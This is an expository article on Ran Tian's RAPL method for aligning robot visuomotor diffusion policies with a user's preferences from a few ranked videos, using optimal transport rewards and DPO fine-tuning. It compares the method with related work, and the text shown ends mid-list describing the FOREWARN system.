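# Ran Tian's work on aligning visuomotor robot policies with minimal human feedback

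## Why robots need human preferences, and why few are available

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces its subject with a robot arm that has learned to pick up a bag of chips by imitating many people who steered it by remote control. The robot's new user wants it to hold the bag by the edges so the chips stay whole, but it often squeezes the middle. The robot can pick up the bag, but nothing in its training showed it how this user prefers the task done.

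The lead author, Ran (Thomas) Tian, is a robotics researcher who works on preference alignment, which means adjusting a trained model to do what people want. With colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University, he developed Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), a method that teaches a robot what a user wants from a small number of videos the user has ranked.

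In this work, "alignment" means getting a robot to do a task the way one user wants. This is much narrower than its meaning in other writing about AI, where it can extend to whether very capable systems will pursue goals that people would endorse. The other two real-robot tasks in the 2024 paper also involve one user's preferences. In one, the user wants the robot to lift a cup of water by its handle, so that the gripper doesn't touch the inside and contaminate the water. In the other, the user wants it to take a fork by the handle and lay it gently in a bowl. How a robot does a task is sometimes hard to separate from whether it succeeds. For example, the "undesired behaviors" that Tian and colleagues want to correct include a fork ending up outside the bowl, which most people would call a failure.

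### Learning by imitation

These robots run on a visuomotor policy, a model that turns camera images directly into robot movements. In *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI*, lecture slides from the last year of his doctorate, Tian contrasts such models with an older way of building robots. In the older approach, engineers chose the quantities that described the scene, wrote down a reward and a safety limit, and had an algorithm search for the best plan. That works well in constrained surroundings where everyone can agree on the state of the world, but kitchens are rarely like that.

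The newer policies learn from demonstrations instead. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's movements, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make those movements as probable as possible. The objective on Tian's slides has no term for what the user wants. It maximises the expected value of P_θ(a* | o, context), where a* is the operator's sequence of actions, o is the opening image and the context is a statement of the task.

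For the real-robot experiments Tian's group used a diffusion policy, a design that Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted from image generators. The policy does not compute a movement in one pass. It starts from random numbers in the shape of a motion plan and removes the noise step by step, following the rule

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ·ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + z)

Here Aᵏ is the plan with k cleaning steps left, O is the recent camera images, and ε is a neural network's estimate of the noise left in the plan. The term z adds a little randomness, while α and γ control the size of each step. The network is trained to predict known noise added to a demonstrated plan, with a penalty equal to the squared error. On real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 cleaning steps but ran the policy with 10, which took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. The robot carries out the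 first part of the plan, then takes new images and plans again.

The randomness lets a diffusion policy represent more than one way to do a task. In one of Chi and colleagues' tests, a robot must push a T-shaped block towards a target and can go round the block on the left or the right. A model that predicted the average of the two routes would drive straight into the block. A diffusion policy can produce either route, depending on the starting noise, and commits to one in each run. Two rival methods in the same test favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, diffusion policies beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average, and Chi and colleagues count the ability to represent several ways of acting among the main advantages.

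Nobody minds which way the robot goes round a block, but the user does mind where it grips a chip bag, and the policy has only the demonstrations to go by. If most operators squeezed the middle in similar situations, a faithful imitation will mostly do the same, even though the user doesn't want that. The selection method in the 2024 tests doesn't help, because the robot draws 100 motion plans from the policy, groups them into four clusters and executes the most likely one, which tends to match what the operators did most often.

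Tian and colleagues trained each starting policy, which they call the reference policy, on 100 demonstrations chosen to cover several ways of doing the task. The mismatch between the policy and the user's preferences therefore came partly from the choice of demonstrations. Such a mixed set is a reasonable stand-in for recordings by many operators with different habits. But it probably also makes the policy easier to correct, since the policy already did what the user wanted some of the time, and fine-tuning only had to make that behaviour more frequent rather than teach a new one.

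Tian concludes that imitation is only "a 'proxy' of the true training objective", which is whatever reward the people giving the demonstrations had in mind. He doesn't expect larger models to remove the problem by themselves. According to the abstract of a talk he gave under the same title in the University of Maryland's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI Seminar* (2025), foundation models (the large general-purpose models now common in robotics) have learned complex daily tasks from massive amounts of data, but robots relying on them "don't inherently become better at doing what humans prefer".

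### Rankings and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Writing a preference down as a formula soon becomes awkward. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the first RAPL paper, gives the example of a hypothetical user who wants a robot to clean the kitchen counter. The user wants plates stacked by colour, cups moved one at a time, food scraps pushed together in large groups, and the expensive espresso machine left alone. A person can recognise all of this in a video at a glance, but it is hard to express as a function of the pixels in a camera image.

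The user could also give new demonstrations in the preferred style. Tian and colleagues respond that people find it easier to compare two or more videos than to give near-optimal demonstrations, citing earlier research rather than a test of their own. This is plausible, since steering a robot arm well takes practice. But the 2024 paper does not compare rankings with an equal effort spent on new demonstrations, so its experiments do not show that ranking is an easier way to teach a robot the user's preferences.

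A preference ranking is a person's ordering of two or more robot videos from better to worse. The standard way to train on such orderings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017 and which has since become the predominant alignment method for language models. It has three stages:

1. The trained model produces several outputs, and a person ranks them.
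2. A second model, the reward model, learns to assign numbers to outputs so that the better-ranked ones score higher. It can then score outputs that the person has never seen.
3. The original model tries things out, receives the reward model's scores, and changes so as to earn higher ones.

In Tian's account, RLHF brings back the explicit reward that imitation had dropped. Older control methods maximised a reward that an engineer wrote as a formula, while RLHF maximises one that comes from people's judgements. His slides have the remark "Model-based principles come back!" beside the last two stages.

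If the reward model learns the wrong criterion from the rankings in the second stage, the third stage will train the robot to do the wrong thing more reliably. A robot's reward model has to work from images, and with few rankings it can easily learn to rely on irrelevant features, such as the background or the arm's appearance.

### What a ranking costs

The time needed to collect human preferences motivates the work. In the 2024 paper's hardware experiments, collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took approximately one day, or about two and a half minutes per ranking over an eight-hour day. At that rate, a user with ten household tasks would need two working weeks, and would spend much of that time resetting the scene and waiting for the robot.

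Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Position*, a later paper on reward models for robots, why human preferences remain hard to collect. People can judge a language model's text as it stands, and developers can run many copies of the model at once and send the results to many annotators. A robot policy produces actions, such as joint movements, that mean little to anyone until a robot carries them out, and the same actions may lead to different results on different attempts. So somebody has to run the hardware in real time, without breaking anything, and restore the starting conditions before the next attempt. According to Tian and colleagues, producing these runs takes more resources than judging them.

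A small study from Tian's work on driving models fits this account, but also shows that judging can be slow. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) asked five participants to rank 500 pairs of traffic simulations by how realistic they looked. A ranking took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene, 9.8 seconds with 20, and 42.1 seconds with 80. From these times, Tian and Goel estimated that one annotator would need about 633 days to rank all the data used in their experiments, and they built their rankings automatically from recorded driving instead. Simulated traffic differs from a robot arm in a laboratory, but if people can compare simple motions in about a second, judgement is unlikely to account for most of the two and a half minutes that a ranking took on the hardware.

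The number of rankings is a slightly awkward measure of effort because a person can compare the same video with many others. For example, 21 recorded runs make 210 possible pairs. If most of the effort goes into running the robot, extra rankings of existing videos may take little work. The 2024 paper reports the number of rankings but not the number of recorded runs, so its figure of one day per 200 rankings is best read as an overall rate for that laboratory and those tasks.

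Language-model developers can instead have a second AI model do the ranking. In 2024 Tian and colleagues did not think this would work for robots, because different robots use different cameras and sensors, and no good open model could take in all of them and judge the robots' behaviour. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have since made such judges available. In 2026 Tian and colleagues tested three reward models, including one that used OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that all three gave high scores to behaviour that people would reject. They still used human rankings as the standard for measuring the models.

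Researchers can reduce the human effort by making each ranking easier to give or by needing fewer rankings. RAPL needs fewer because it uses them only to fine-tune the network that compresses camera images. In the real-robot tests it used 20 rankings per task, which the 2024 paper presents as a fivefold reduction.

### Tian and the two RAPL papers

Tian earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Masayoshi Tomizuka and Andrea Bajcsy, who is at Carnegie Mellon. He first worked on motion planning and control, including papers with both advisers on how robots should model the people around them. From 2022 he was also a long-term intern at Waymo, the driverless-car company, where he worked on the initial training of driving models, aligning them with preferences, and making versions small enough to run on board. He is now a research scientist in the Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research group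 at NVIDIA Research, according to his NVIDIA staff page, *Thomas Tian*.

As a student, Tian described his subject on his website as "safe alignment between embodied agents and humans". Embodied agents are robots, cars and other machines that act in the physical world. The closing slide of his lecture states the view behind RAPL more precisely: "We need robot representations to understand what 'matters' to us." A representation here is the compressed version of an image that a network produces. If the compression loses the difference between the edge of a bag and its middle, no reward computed from the representation can take that difference into account.

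The first RAPL paper appeared in October 2023 and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. All its rankings came from a program with a known reward formula, which stood in for a human user and judged videos of simulated tasks, such as pushing objects to a goal while avoiding a forbidden zone. This suited a first test because Tian and colleagues could vary the number of rankings at will and compare the learned reward with the correct one. It also removed much of what makes people difficult to learn from, such as inconsistency. In the conclusion, Tian and colleagues proposed trying real human feedback and robotic hardware next, and called for methods that cope with noisy answers and for feedback from more than one person.

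The December 2024 paper added hardware experiments and human feedback. Yilin Wu of Carnegie Mellon joined the original authors, and the group fine-tuned diffusion policies on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, for the cup, chips and fork tasks. The paper describes a single end-user throughout, who ranks the videos and later judges the result, so it leaves open how to handle several people with different preferences.

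The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. In June 2026, the publication list of the CMU Intent Lab, Bajcsy's research group, still listed it as a preprint. The list can be out of date, though. It listed the 2026 paper on reward models as "under review", and that paper has since been published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

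## Learning a reward from ranked videos

RAPL starts with an image encoder already trained on ordinary pictures. It then trains the encoder on the user's rankings so that videos the user likes about equally have similar embeddings, the short lists of numbers the encoder produces for each frame. RAPL scores a new robot video by how closely its embeddings resemble those of a video the user likes, so the reward needs no separate training.

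### Turning a ranking into a training example

The user watches three videos and ranks them A, B and C, from best to worst. Tian and colleagues use A as the anchor and tune the encoder so that B lies closer to A than C does. B would make a poor anchor, because the ranking shows that B is closer to A in quality than C is, but not whether B is closer to A or to C.

The method assumes that the user also has an internal encoder that keeps only the details they care about. Ideally, the robot's encoder would agree with the user's on every possible set of three videos. But nobody can observe the user's encoder, and the possible sets are endless, so the method uses the sets the user has ranked as a sample.

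To score the encoder on one ranking, Tian and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

Here d₁ is the distance between the best video and the middle one, and d₂ is the distance between the best and the worst. P is the probability the encoder assigns to the user's ordering. It is one half when d₁ and d₂ are equal, and it rises as the worst video moves away from the best one or the middle video moves closer to it. Training adjusts the encoder to raise P across all the rankings.

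### Measuring the distance between two videos

RAPL compares videos using optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to match one set of points to another. Comparing them frame by frame, first with first and second with second, would penalise a robot that does the right thing half a second late. Each frame's embedding is a point, and in a video of T frames each point has weight 1/T. Moving weight from frame x of one video to frame y of the other has a cost c(x, y). A typical choice is cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

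A transport plan μ is a table showing how much weight goes from each frame of one video to each frame of the other. Every row and every column must add up to 1/T, so no frame can be left out. The distance between the videos is the total cost of the cheapest plan μ*:

d = Σ c(xₜ, yₛ) · μ*(t, s), summed over all pairs of frames t and s

Finding the exact optimum takes too long in practice, so Tian and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which minimises Σ c·μ − ε·H(μ). H(μ) is the entropy of the plan μ, which measures how evenly it spreads the weight, and ε sets how much the entropy counts. The entropy term makes the problem quick to solve but the matching slightly less precise.

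The 2024 paper has a minus sign in front of the sum that defines d. This must be an error, because combined with the formula for P, it would train the encoder to push the better video away from the anchor. In Tian's lecture slides, the preferred video has the smaller distance, which is consistent with the positive sign used here.

Suppose that each video has only two frames, so each frame carries a weight of 1/2. Matching first with first and second with second costs 0.1 per pair for the better video and 0.6 per pair for the worse one. Mismatched frames cost more, so the cheapest plan avoids them. The distances are then:

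- better video: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1
- worse video: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6

The probability of the right order is e^(−0.1) / (e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.6)) = 0.62, which is not much better than chance. If tuning makes the encoder more sensitive to where the gripper holds the bag, and the distances change to 0.05 and 1.5, the probability rises to 0.81. With cosine distance, it cannot exceed 0.88 because the two distances can differ by at most 2.

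### From distance to reward

Once the encoder is ready, the anchor's place goes to a reference video, which shows the task done as the user likes it. Each frame xₜ of a new robot video earns the reward

r(t) = −Σ c(xₜ, yₛ) · μ*(t, s), summed over the frames s of the reference video

In the example before tuning, each frame of the better video has a reward of −0.05 and each frame of the worse one has a reward of −0.3, for totals of −0.1 and −0.6. The total reward is always the negative of the distance, so training that moves the two distances apart also moves the total rewards apart.

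Earlier robotics work had used the same reward formula. According to the appendix to Tian and colleagues' 2023 paper, tuning the encoder by imitation was the key to one earlier method's success, but this requires a record of the operator's actions. RAPL needs only the videos and the user's rankings.

In simulation, Tian and colleagues kept ten reference videos and matched each new robot video to the reference with the lowest transport cost. A video of a robot doing the task in an unusual but acceptable way can therefore still have a good match. But if one reference were bad, every video that resembled it would get a high reward.

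RAPL uses ten reference videos, while direct reward prediction, the baseline that maps an image to a reward, uses none, so it matters where the ten came from. The main text of both papers calls them expert demonstrations, which suggests that RAPL received extra input. The 2023 appendix instead describes them as preferred videos from the ranked set. In that case nobody had to record new videos, but somebody still had to choose the ten. The separate rankings don't contain enough information to pick ten of expert quality. Each ranking covered only three videos, and the simulated videos had true rewards spread about evenly from bad to good, so the best of three random videos would on average be only three quarters of the way up the range. Tian and colleagues don't explain which videos served as references on the real robot.

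Optimal transport also ignores the order of the frames. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a demonstration in which a robot stays put for two frames and then moves to a new position. A robot that moves there and comes straight back produces the same three frames in a different order, and gets a perfect score. They also point out that a frame's reward depends on the whole video, so the same opening move can get different rewards depending on what follows. This can make reinforcement learning less stable.

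Some tolerance for differences in timing is useful. Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *See to Touch*, note that a robot that starts one frame late gets only a light penalty. But ignoring order can hurt performance. On nine simulated tabletop tasks, Fu and colleagues raised the average success rate from 35.5% with plain transport to 61.1%, partly by matching frames only with others from about the same moment. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, list RAPL among the methods that ignore order. They sped up most of each demonstration and found that robots trained with plain transport earned 4% of the expert's score on average, compared with 50% for robots trained with a reward that checks the order of the steps.

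Both groups used an encoder that they had not tuned on rankings, so they tested only RAPL's transport step. Tuning can't fully solve the problem, because the encoder processes one frame at a time. This probably mattered little in Tian's simulations, where a single frame shows whether two objects are close together or the robot has entered a forbidden zone. It would matter more with a drawer, since opening and closing it produce nearly the same frames in reverse order.

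### Why all the rankings go to the encoder

Direct reward prediction has to learn from the same rankings both which image features matter and how to turn them into a reward. RAPL fixes in advance how the reward is computed. This choice is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to infer a reward from good behaviour. In that tradition, the right reward is one that makes the robot's behaviour indistinguishable from what the person would ideally do. On that view, the reward can measure how far the robot's features are from those of a good example, so RAPL only has to learn which features to compare.

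In simulation, Tian and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a small image network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They replaced its last layer with a new one that has 32 outputs and used the rankings to train only that layer. The new layer takes 512 inputs, so it has about 16,400 adjustable values, compared with some 11 million in the whole network. Having so few values to train helps explain how 150 rankings could be enough.

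It also limits what the network can learn from the rankings. The new layer can select and combine features that the network already extracts, but it can't recover details that the earlier layers have dropped. Direct reward prediction had the same restriction and used the same 150 rankings.

### Checking the reward before using it

Looking at the transport plans is one way to spot a bad reward before training a robot on it. Tian and colleagues drew them as grids, with the robot's frames down the side and the reference video's frames along the top. With RAPL's encoder, a preferred video produced a bright diagonal because each frame matched the corresponding frame in the reference. A disliked video produced an even grey because no frame matched better than any other. Two encoders that had not learned from rankings produced blurred patterns for both videos.

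Attention maps show which parts of an image contribute most to the embedding. RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects, the point of contact and the goal area, while the network trained on the same rankings to predict reward directly responded to the robot arm and the background. With 300 rankings, that network's attention shifted slightly towards the objects but stayed largely on the arm. The maps are consistent with direct prediction having picked up accidental patterns, although the published figure shows only two snapshots from each set of videos.

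Tian and colleagues checked the learned reward in simulation, where the true reward is known. For each of 100 videos, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rewards over the course of the video. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards put the frames in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. In the grouping task, a Franka arm has to push two objects to a goal together. The clutter task adds distracting objects and colours.

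| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport with MVP encoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Transport with MVP encoder, tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport with ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport with R3M encoder | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

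The ImageNet encoder is the most informative comparison in the table because it uses the same type of network, starting data and transport reward as RAPL, but is not tuned on rankings. In the grouping task, the correlation is −0.09 without this tuning and 0.59 with it, so the transport formula and the reference videos can't account for RAPL's result by themselves.

The other off-the-shelf encoders did about as badly. MVP learned by filling in hidden patches of video frames, and Tian and colleagues suspect that this favours pixel detail over what a user would care about. They also tried TCC, an encoder that learns how far along a task is by lining up 500 demonstrations. It rewards moving any object closer to the goal, even when the user wants both objects to move together. In a simpler test where only progress mattered, policies trained with TCC ended up about as successful as those trained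 with RAPL.

Even RAPL's correlations of about 0.6 are only moderate, and they compare frames within a video. On the real robot, Tian and colleagues needed the reward to rank whole videos, and a reward that compares frames well could still rank videos poorly. A real user's preferences also come without a formula to check the reward against. The nearest equivalent would be to hold out some of the user's rankings and count how often the reward reproduces them, but Tian and colleagues report no such test for the cup, chips and fork tasks.

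The 2023 appendix shows that a robot can learn to maximize a wrong reward and still fail at its task. When a robot was trained on the grouping task with direct reward prediction, its score under the learned reward rose until it looked successful, but its true success rate stayed near zero.

### Using the reward on a different robot

If a reward depends on the objects and not on the arm, it should still work when the arm changes. A user could then rank videos of one robot and reuse the learned reward on another. Tian and colleagues tuned the encoder on videos of a Franka arm and applied it to a Kuka arm, still using a Franka video as the reference. RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.47 with the true reward, compared with 0.31 for direct reward prediction.

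Both methods' correlation fell by about a fifth in the move to the Kuka, so RAPL's was higher there because it started higher. The methods differed much more in how often their policies succeeded. Kuka policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the true reward, while policies trained with the alternative rewards rarely succeeded.

Another test used simple stick-shaped robots that push objects around a flat surface. With a reward learned from videos of a short stick, the short stick grouped the objects successfully about 60% of the time, and a medium stick about 80%. The 2023 paper reports this as a 33% improvement and the 2024 paper as 20%, based on the same figures. The result suggests that the reward was not specific to the short stick's way of moving. It doesn't mean that the reward improved in the transfer, because a longer stick is better at keeping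 objects together. All of these transfers were done in simulation, and only the robot changed between scenes.

### An alternative that leaves the encoder alone

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a newer method that also combines optimal transport with a handful of human judgements but does not tune the encoder. VOTP uses S3D, a network trained on a large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. S3D turns a whole clip into one embedding, so it can capture movement that no single frame shows.

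VOTP matches clips with clips, where RAPL matches frames with frames. A person compares about ten pairs of clips, and optimal transport then matches those clips to a large unlabelled collection. If the person preferred clip A to clip B, and two new clips C and D match A and B respectively, VOTP infers that C is better than D. The score for a new pair adds up the evidence from all the labelled pairs:

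S(C, D) = Σ Rᵢⱼ · (μᵢC · μⱼD − μᵢD · μⱼC)

Rᵢⱼ is 1 if the person preferred clip j to clip i, −1 if they preferred i, and 0 if they had no preference or never compared the two. The term μᵢC is the weight the transport plan gives to matching clip i with clip C. A positive total means D is probably better, and a negative total means C probably is. VOTP discards pairs with weak scores and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest, plus the original ten.

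On four simulated tabletop tasks, robots trained from ten labels alone succeeded 31.0% of the time on average. Adding the inferred labels raised this to 67.6%, close to the 71.0% achieved with the true reward. The inferred labels were more than 90% accurate in six of the seven tasks where Luu and colleagues measured them, and 67% accurate in the seventh, sweeping a puck into a hole. With inferred labels added, a real robot arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts after training from five labels, and opened a drawer in seven of ten after training from ten labels. Without the inferred labels, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task.

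These results weaken the general case for tuning the encoder. Tian and colleagues had tested their frozen encoders only on single images, and Luu and colleagues found that video encoders generally did better than image encoders, including R3M. Luu and colleagues' frozen encoder also remained effective despite distractions, which is a main goal of tuning. When they changed the lighting, textures or background in two of the tasks, average success stayed between about 74% and 82%, compared with 78% in the original scenes.

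The case for tuning is stronger when the user cares about how the robot does the task. Most of VOTP's labels came from a program that judged clips by the task's own reward, such as whether a door was opening. A general video encoder probably detects such progress easily. Whether a gripper holds a bag by its edge or its middle is a much smaller visual difference. Luu and colleagues did not test such preferences or compare VOTP with RAPL. They acknowledge that VOTP depends on how well the encoder captures "nuanced behaviors in precision manipulation" and suggest better encoders as a next step.

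## Fine-tuning the robot's policy with generated rankings

RAPL's reward can judge a video of a finished run, but the aim is a policy that behaves well in the first place. In the hardware tests, Tian and colleagues had the reward rank videos in the user's place and then trained the policy on these synthetic rankings. For each of the three tasks, they:

1. recorded 100 demonstrations and trained a diffusion policy on them
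2. ran this reference policy from varied starting positions and filmed the runs
3. asked the user for 20 preference rankings of the videos
4. trained the RAPL reward on the 20 rankings
5. used the reward to produce 200 synthetic rankings
6. updated the policy on the synthetic rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The policy's input was the current and previous images from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist and one facing the scene. The user wanted the robot to lift the cup by the handle and hold the chip bag by the edges. For the fork, the user wanted both a grip on the handle and a gentle release, so ranking the robot's behavior means deciding whether touching the tines is worse than dropping the fork from too high, and the ranking doesn't record the reason for that decision.

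*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the same three tasks and described the demonstrations in more detail. The robot gripped the handle in half of the cup demonstrations and the top edge in half of the bag demonstrations. It both gripped the handle and released the fork low in only a quarter of the fork demonstrations. If the 2024 demonstrations had a similar mix, the policy was trained on about 50 good examples each for the cup and the bag, but only about 25 for the fork.

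### Why Tian and colleagues chose DPO

In simulation, Tian's group had trained policies by reinforcement learning, and failed attempts used only computing time. This approach was much less practical on a real arm. Tian and colleagues point out that accurate simulators are often unavailable for real tasks, especially those involving objects that change shape, and that reinforcement learning on physical robots is still an open research problem. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that each update in the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF needs fresh samples from the current model, which on a robot arm would mean running the hardware again for every sample.

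DPO needs no new runs during training because it updates the policy on a fixed set of ranked pairs. But reinforcement learning can also fine-tune diffusion policies. *FDPP* (2025) did this with a reward learned from human preferences and tested the method on two robotic tasks with three sets of preferences.

### How DPO uses a ranked pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. They started from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a policy π that earns a high reward r without moving far from the reference policy π_ref. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The best policy is then

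π(a | o) = π_ref(a | o) · exp(r(o, a)/β) / Z(o)

Here o is the opening image, a is a motion plan, and Z(o) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Compared with the reference policy, the best policy gives more probability to high-reward plans and less to low-reward ones.

Z(o) is expensive to compute, but DPO can do without it. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(o). When two plans start from the same image, they share the same Z(o), so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference, and the loss for a ranked pair therefore contains no separate reward model:

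L = −log σ( β log[π(a⁺ | o)/π_ref(a⁺ | o)] − β log[π(a⁻ | o)/π_ref(a⁻ | o)] )

The preferred plan is a⁺, the other plan is a⁻, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability.

Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0 at first. The formula gives the preferred plan a probability of 0.5 of winning the comparison, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the scaled log-ratios are +0.4 for the preferred plan and −0.6 for the other. The difference is 1.0, so the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If β is 1, the policy has become 1.5 times as likely to produce the preferred plan and about half as likely to produce the other.

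A pair has less influence once the policy orders it correctly, because its weight in the update is 1 minus the probability. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −0.2 and −1.2 would also give a loss of 0.31, even though both plans would have become less likely. The lost probability would go to unranked plans, which is worrying on a physical robot. In their traffic-model work, Tian and Goel tracked both likelihoods during training and found that the preferred one rose while the other fell. The 2024 tests on the robot arm don't include this check.

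The formula in the 2024 paper has two misprints. The first puts the worse plan in the reference term of the preferred plan's log-ratio, which changes the size of the loss but not the direction of training. The second is a stray minus sign, which would train the robot to favour the worse plans.

### Choices left to anyone repeating the experiment

DPO needs the probability of a plan under the policy, and Tian and colleagues don't explain how they computed it. For a language model, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. A diffusion policy can reach the same plan through countless sequences of denoising steps, so an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all those sequences. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes this calculation as intractable.

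Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues developed for image generators, gets around the problem by using the model's error at predicting noise. It adds known noise to both plans in a pair and measures how well the fine-tuned policy and the reference policy can identify that noise. A lower error stands in for a higher likelihood. In the form given in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss is

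L = −log σ(−w·Δ), where Δ = [E(a⁺) − E_ref(a⁺)] − [E(a⁻) − E_ref(a⁻)]

E is the fine-tuned policy's squared error, E_ref is the reference policy's, and w combines β with the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.10 on both plans, and fine-tuning lowers it to 0.08 on the preferred plan and raises it to 0.13 on the other. Then Δ is −0.05. With w = 20, the probability is again 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

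This method works on real robots, but the gains are uneven. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) used it to teach robot arms particular ways of folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Each preference had 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one. DPO beat ordinary imitation of the wanted folds in only five of nine tests and averaged slightly lower, at 0.55 against 0.56. RKO, a variant they devised, labels each example as good or bad and gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike. It averaged 0.69 and beat imitation in all nine tests. Each test had ten runs and scores varied widely, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but DPO is not an obvious first choice for a new experiment.

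*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) computes the likelihood differently. Each denoising step is a random draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to calculate. Adding the log-ratios of all the steps gives the log-ratio for the path that produced the plan. Vatsa and colleagues argue that this avoids the bias of approximate likelihoods. However, it requires saving every intermediate version of the plan while the robot runs, so a laboratory would have to choose this method before collecting its data.

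They also designed their loss to tolerate mistaken rankings, and report that it still worked well with 30% of the labels corrupted. Synthetic rankings will contain mistakes too, but these may be harder to tolerate than scattered errors, because if RAPL's reward gives the wrong score to one kind of grip, it will probably do so every time.

In Tian and colleagues' formula, both plans in a pair start from the same image, so Z(o) cancels. But they filmed the policy from varied starting positions and don't explain how they paired the videos. Some mismatch is inevitable, because nobody can put a soft bag back in exactly the same shape. Moletta and colleagues allowed the good and bad examples in a pair to have different images, which is convenient but departs from the reasoning behind DPO.

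The choice of reference videos for the real robot is also open. They could be the top-ranked videos from the user's 20 rankings, which would require no extra effort, or the user could pick a few of the 100 demonstrations, which would count as extra human feedback.

### Fewer judgements, but not fewer robot runs

RAPL's reward scores videos, so the robot must carry out a plan before the reward can score it. Synthetic rankings therefore reduce the number of human judgements needed for a given set of pairs, but not the number of robot runs.

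The number of runs needed for 200 pairs depends on how the pairs are formed. If each pair uses two new runs, the robot has to complete 400. If the runs in a pair only have to share a starting position, 100 runs would be enough, with five from each of 20 positions, since five videos make ten pairs. If the starting positions don't have to match, 21 videos are enough, as in the earlier example. It is hard to say how much of a working day the synthetic rankings saved without knowing which of these is closest to what Tian's group did.

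### Ranking by closeness to existing demonstrations

Tian and Goel removed the human judgements in their 2025 work at Waymo. Their method, DPA-OMF, works on a model that simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds. The method also uses optimal transport to compare behaviour with a good example, but the examples come from the model's training recordings, which show what the real road users did next in every traffic scene.

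For each scene, the model produced 64 possible continuations. The method ranked them by how closely they matched the real outcome on hand-chosen features such as collisions, distance from the road's edge and speed. It then paired the 16 closest, as preferred examples, with the 16 farthest, as unpreferred ones. Tian and Goel trained the model on these 16 pairs per scene with a method closely related to DPO.

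The model's realism score on Waymo's benchmark rose from 0.721 to 0.739, mostly because vehicles kept to the road better. Training the model to imitate the closest continuations, without showing it any bad ones, raised the score only to 0.723. This is good evidence that contrasting good continuations with bad ones helps the model learn. But the benchmark describes road users with the same features as the ranking method, so some of the gain may come from using similar measures in training and testing.

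The experiments also showed that training on too few rankings can make the model worse. With an average of half a ranking per scene, the model's realism fell below its starting score as it moved away from the reference model. With more rankings, moving the same distance improved performance, which declined again once the model had moved too far. Tian and Goel call this preference over-optimization. A small set of rankings captures only part of what people prefer, and the model learns to satisfy those rankings at the expense of what they leave out.

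This supports the decision to expand 20 human rankings into 200 synthetic ones before updating the robot's policy. It doesn't show that 200 is enough, because one household task and a huge collection of traffic scenes are too different for the numbers to carry over. Synthetic rankings also add no new information about the user, since they only apply the reward's current estimate of the preference, including its errors, to more examples. Tian and colleagues did not test running DPO directly on the 20 human rankings, which would have been a useful comparison.

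DPA-OMF suits driving because the recorded road users mostly behave as people would want. In the chip bag task, many demonstrations show the squeezing that the user wants to avoid, so someone would have to mark the good ones before DPA-OMF could work.

### Choosing a plan while the robot works

Wu and colleagues took a different approach with a system called FOREWARN. It leaves the policy unchanged and selects among the plans the policy already produces:

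1. The policy generates 100 motion plans, and the system groups them into six.
2. A world model, which is a network trained to predict the results of actions, predicts what will happen under each of the six plans.
3. A vision-language model turns each prediction into a short description, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
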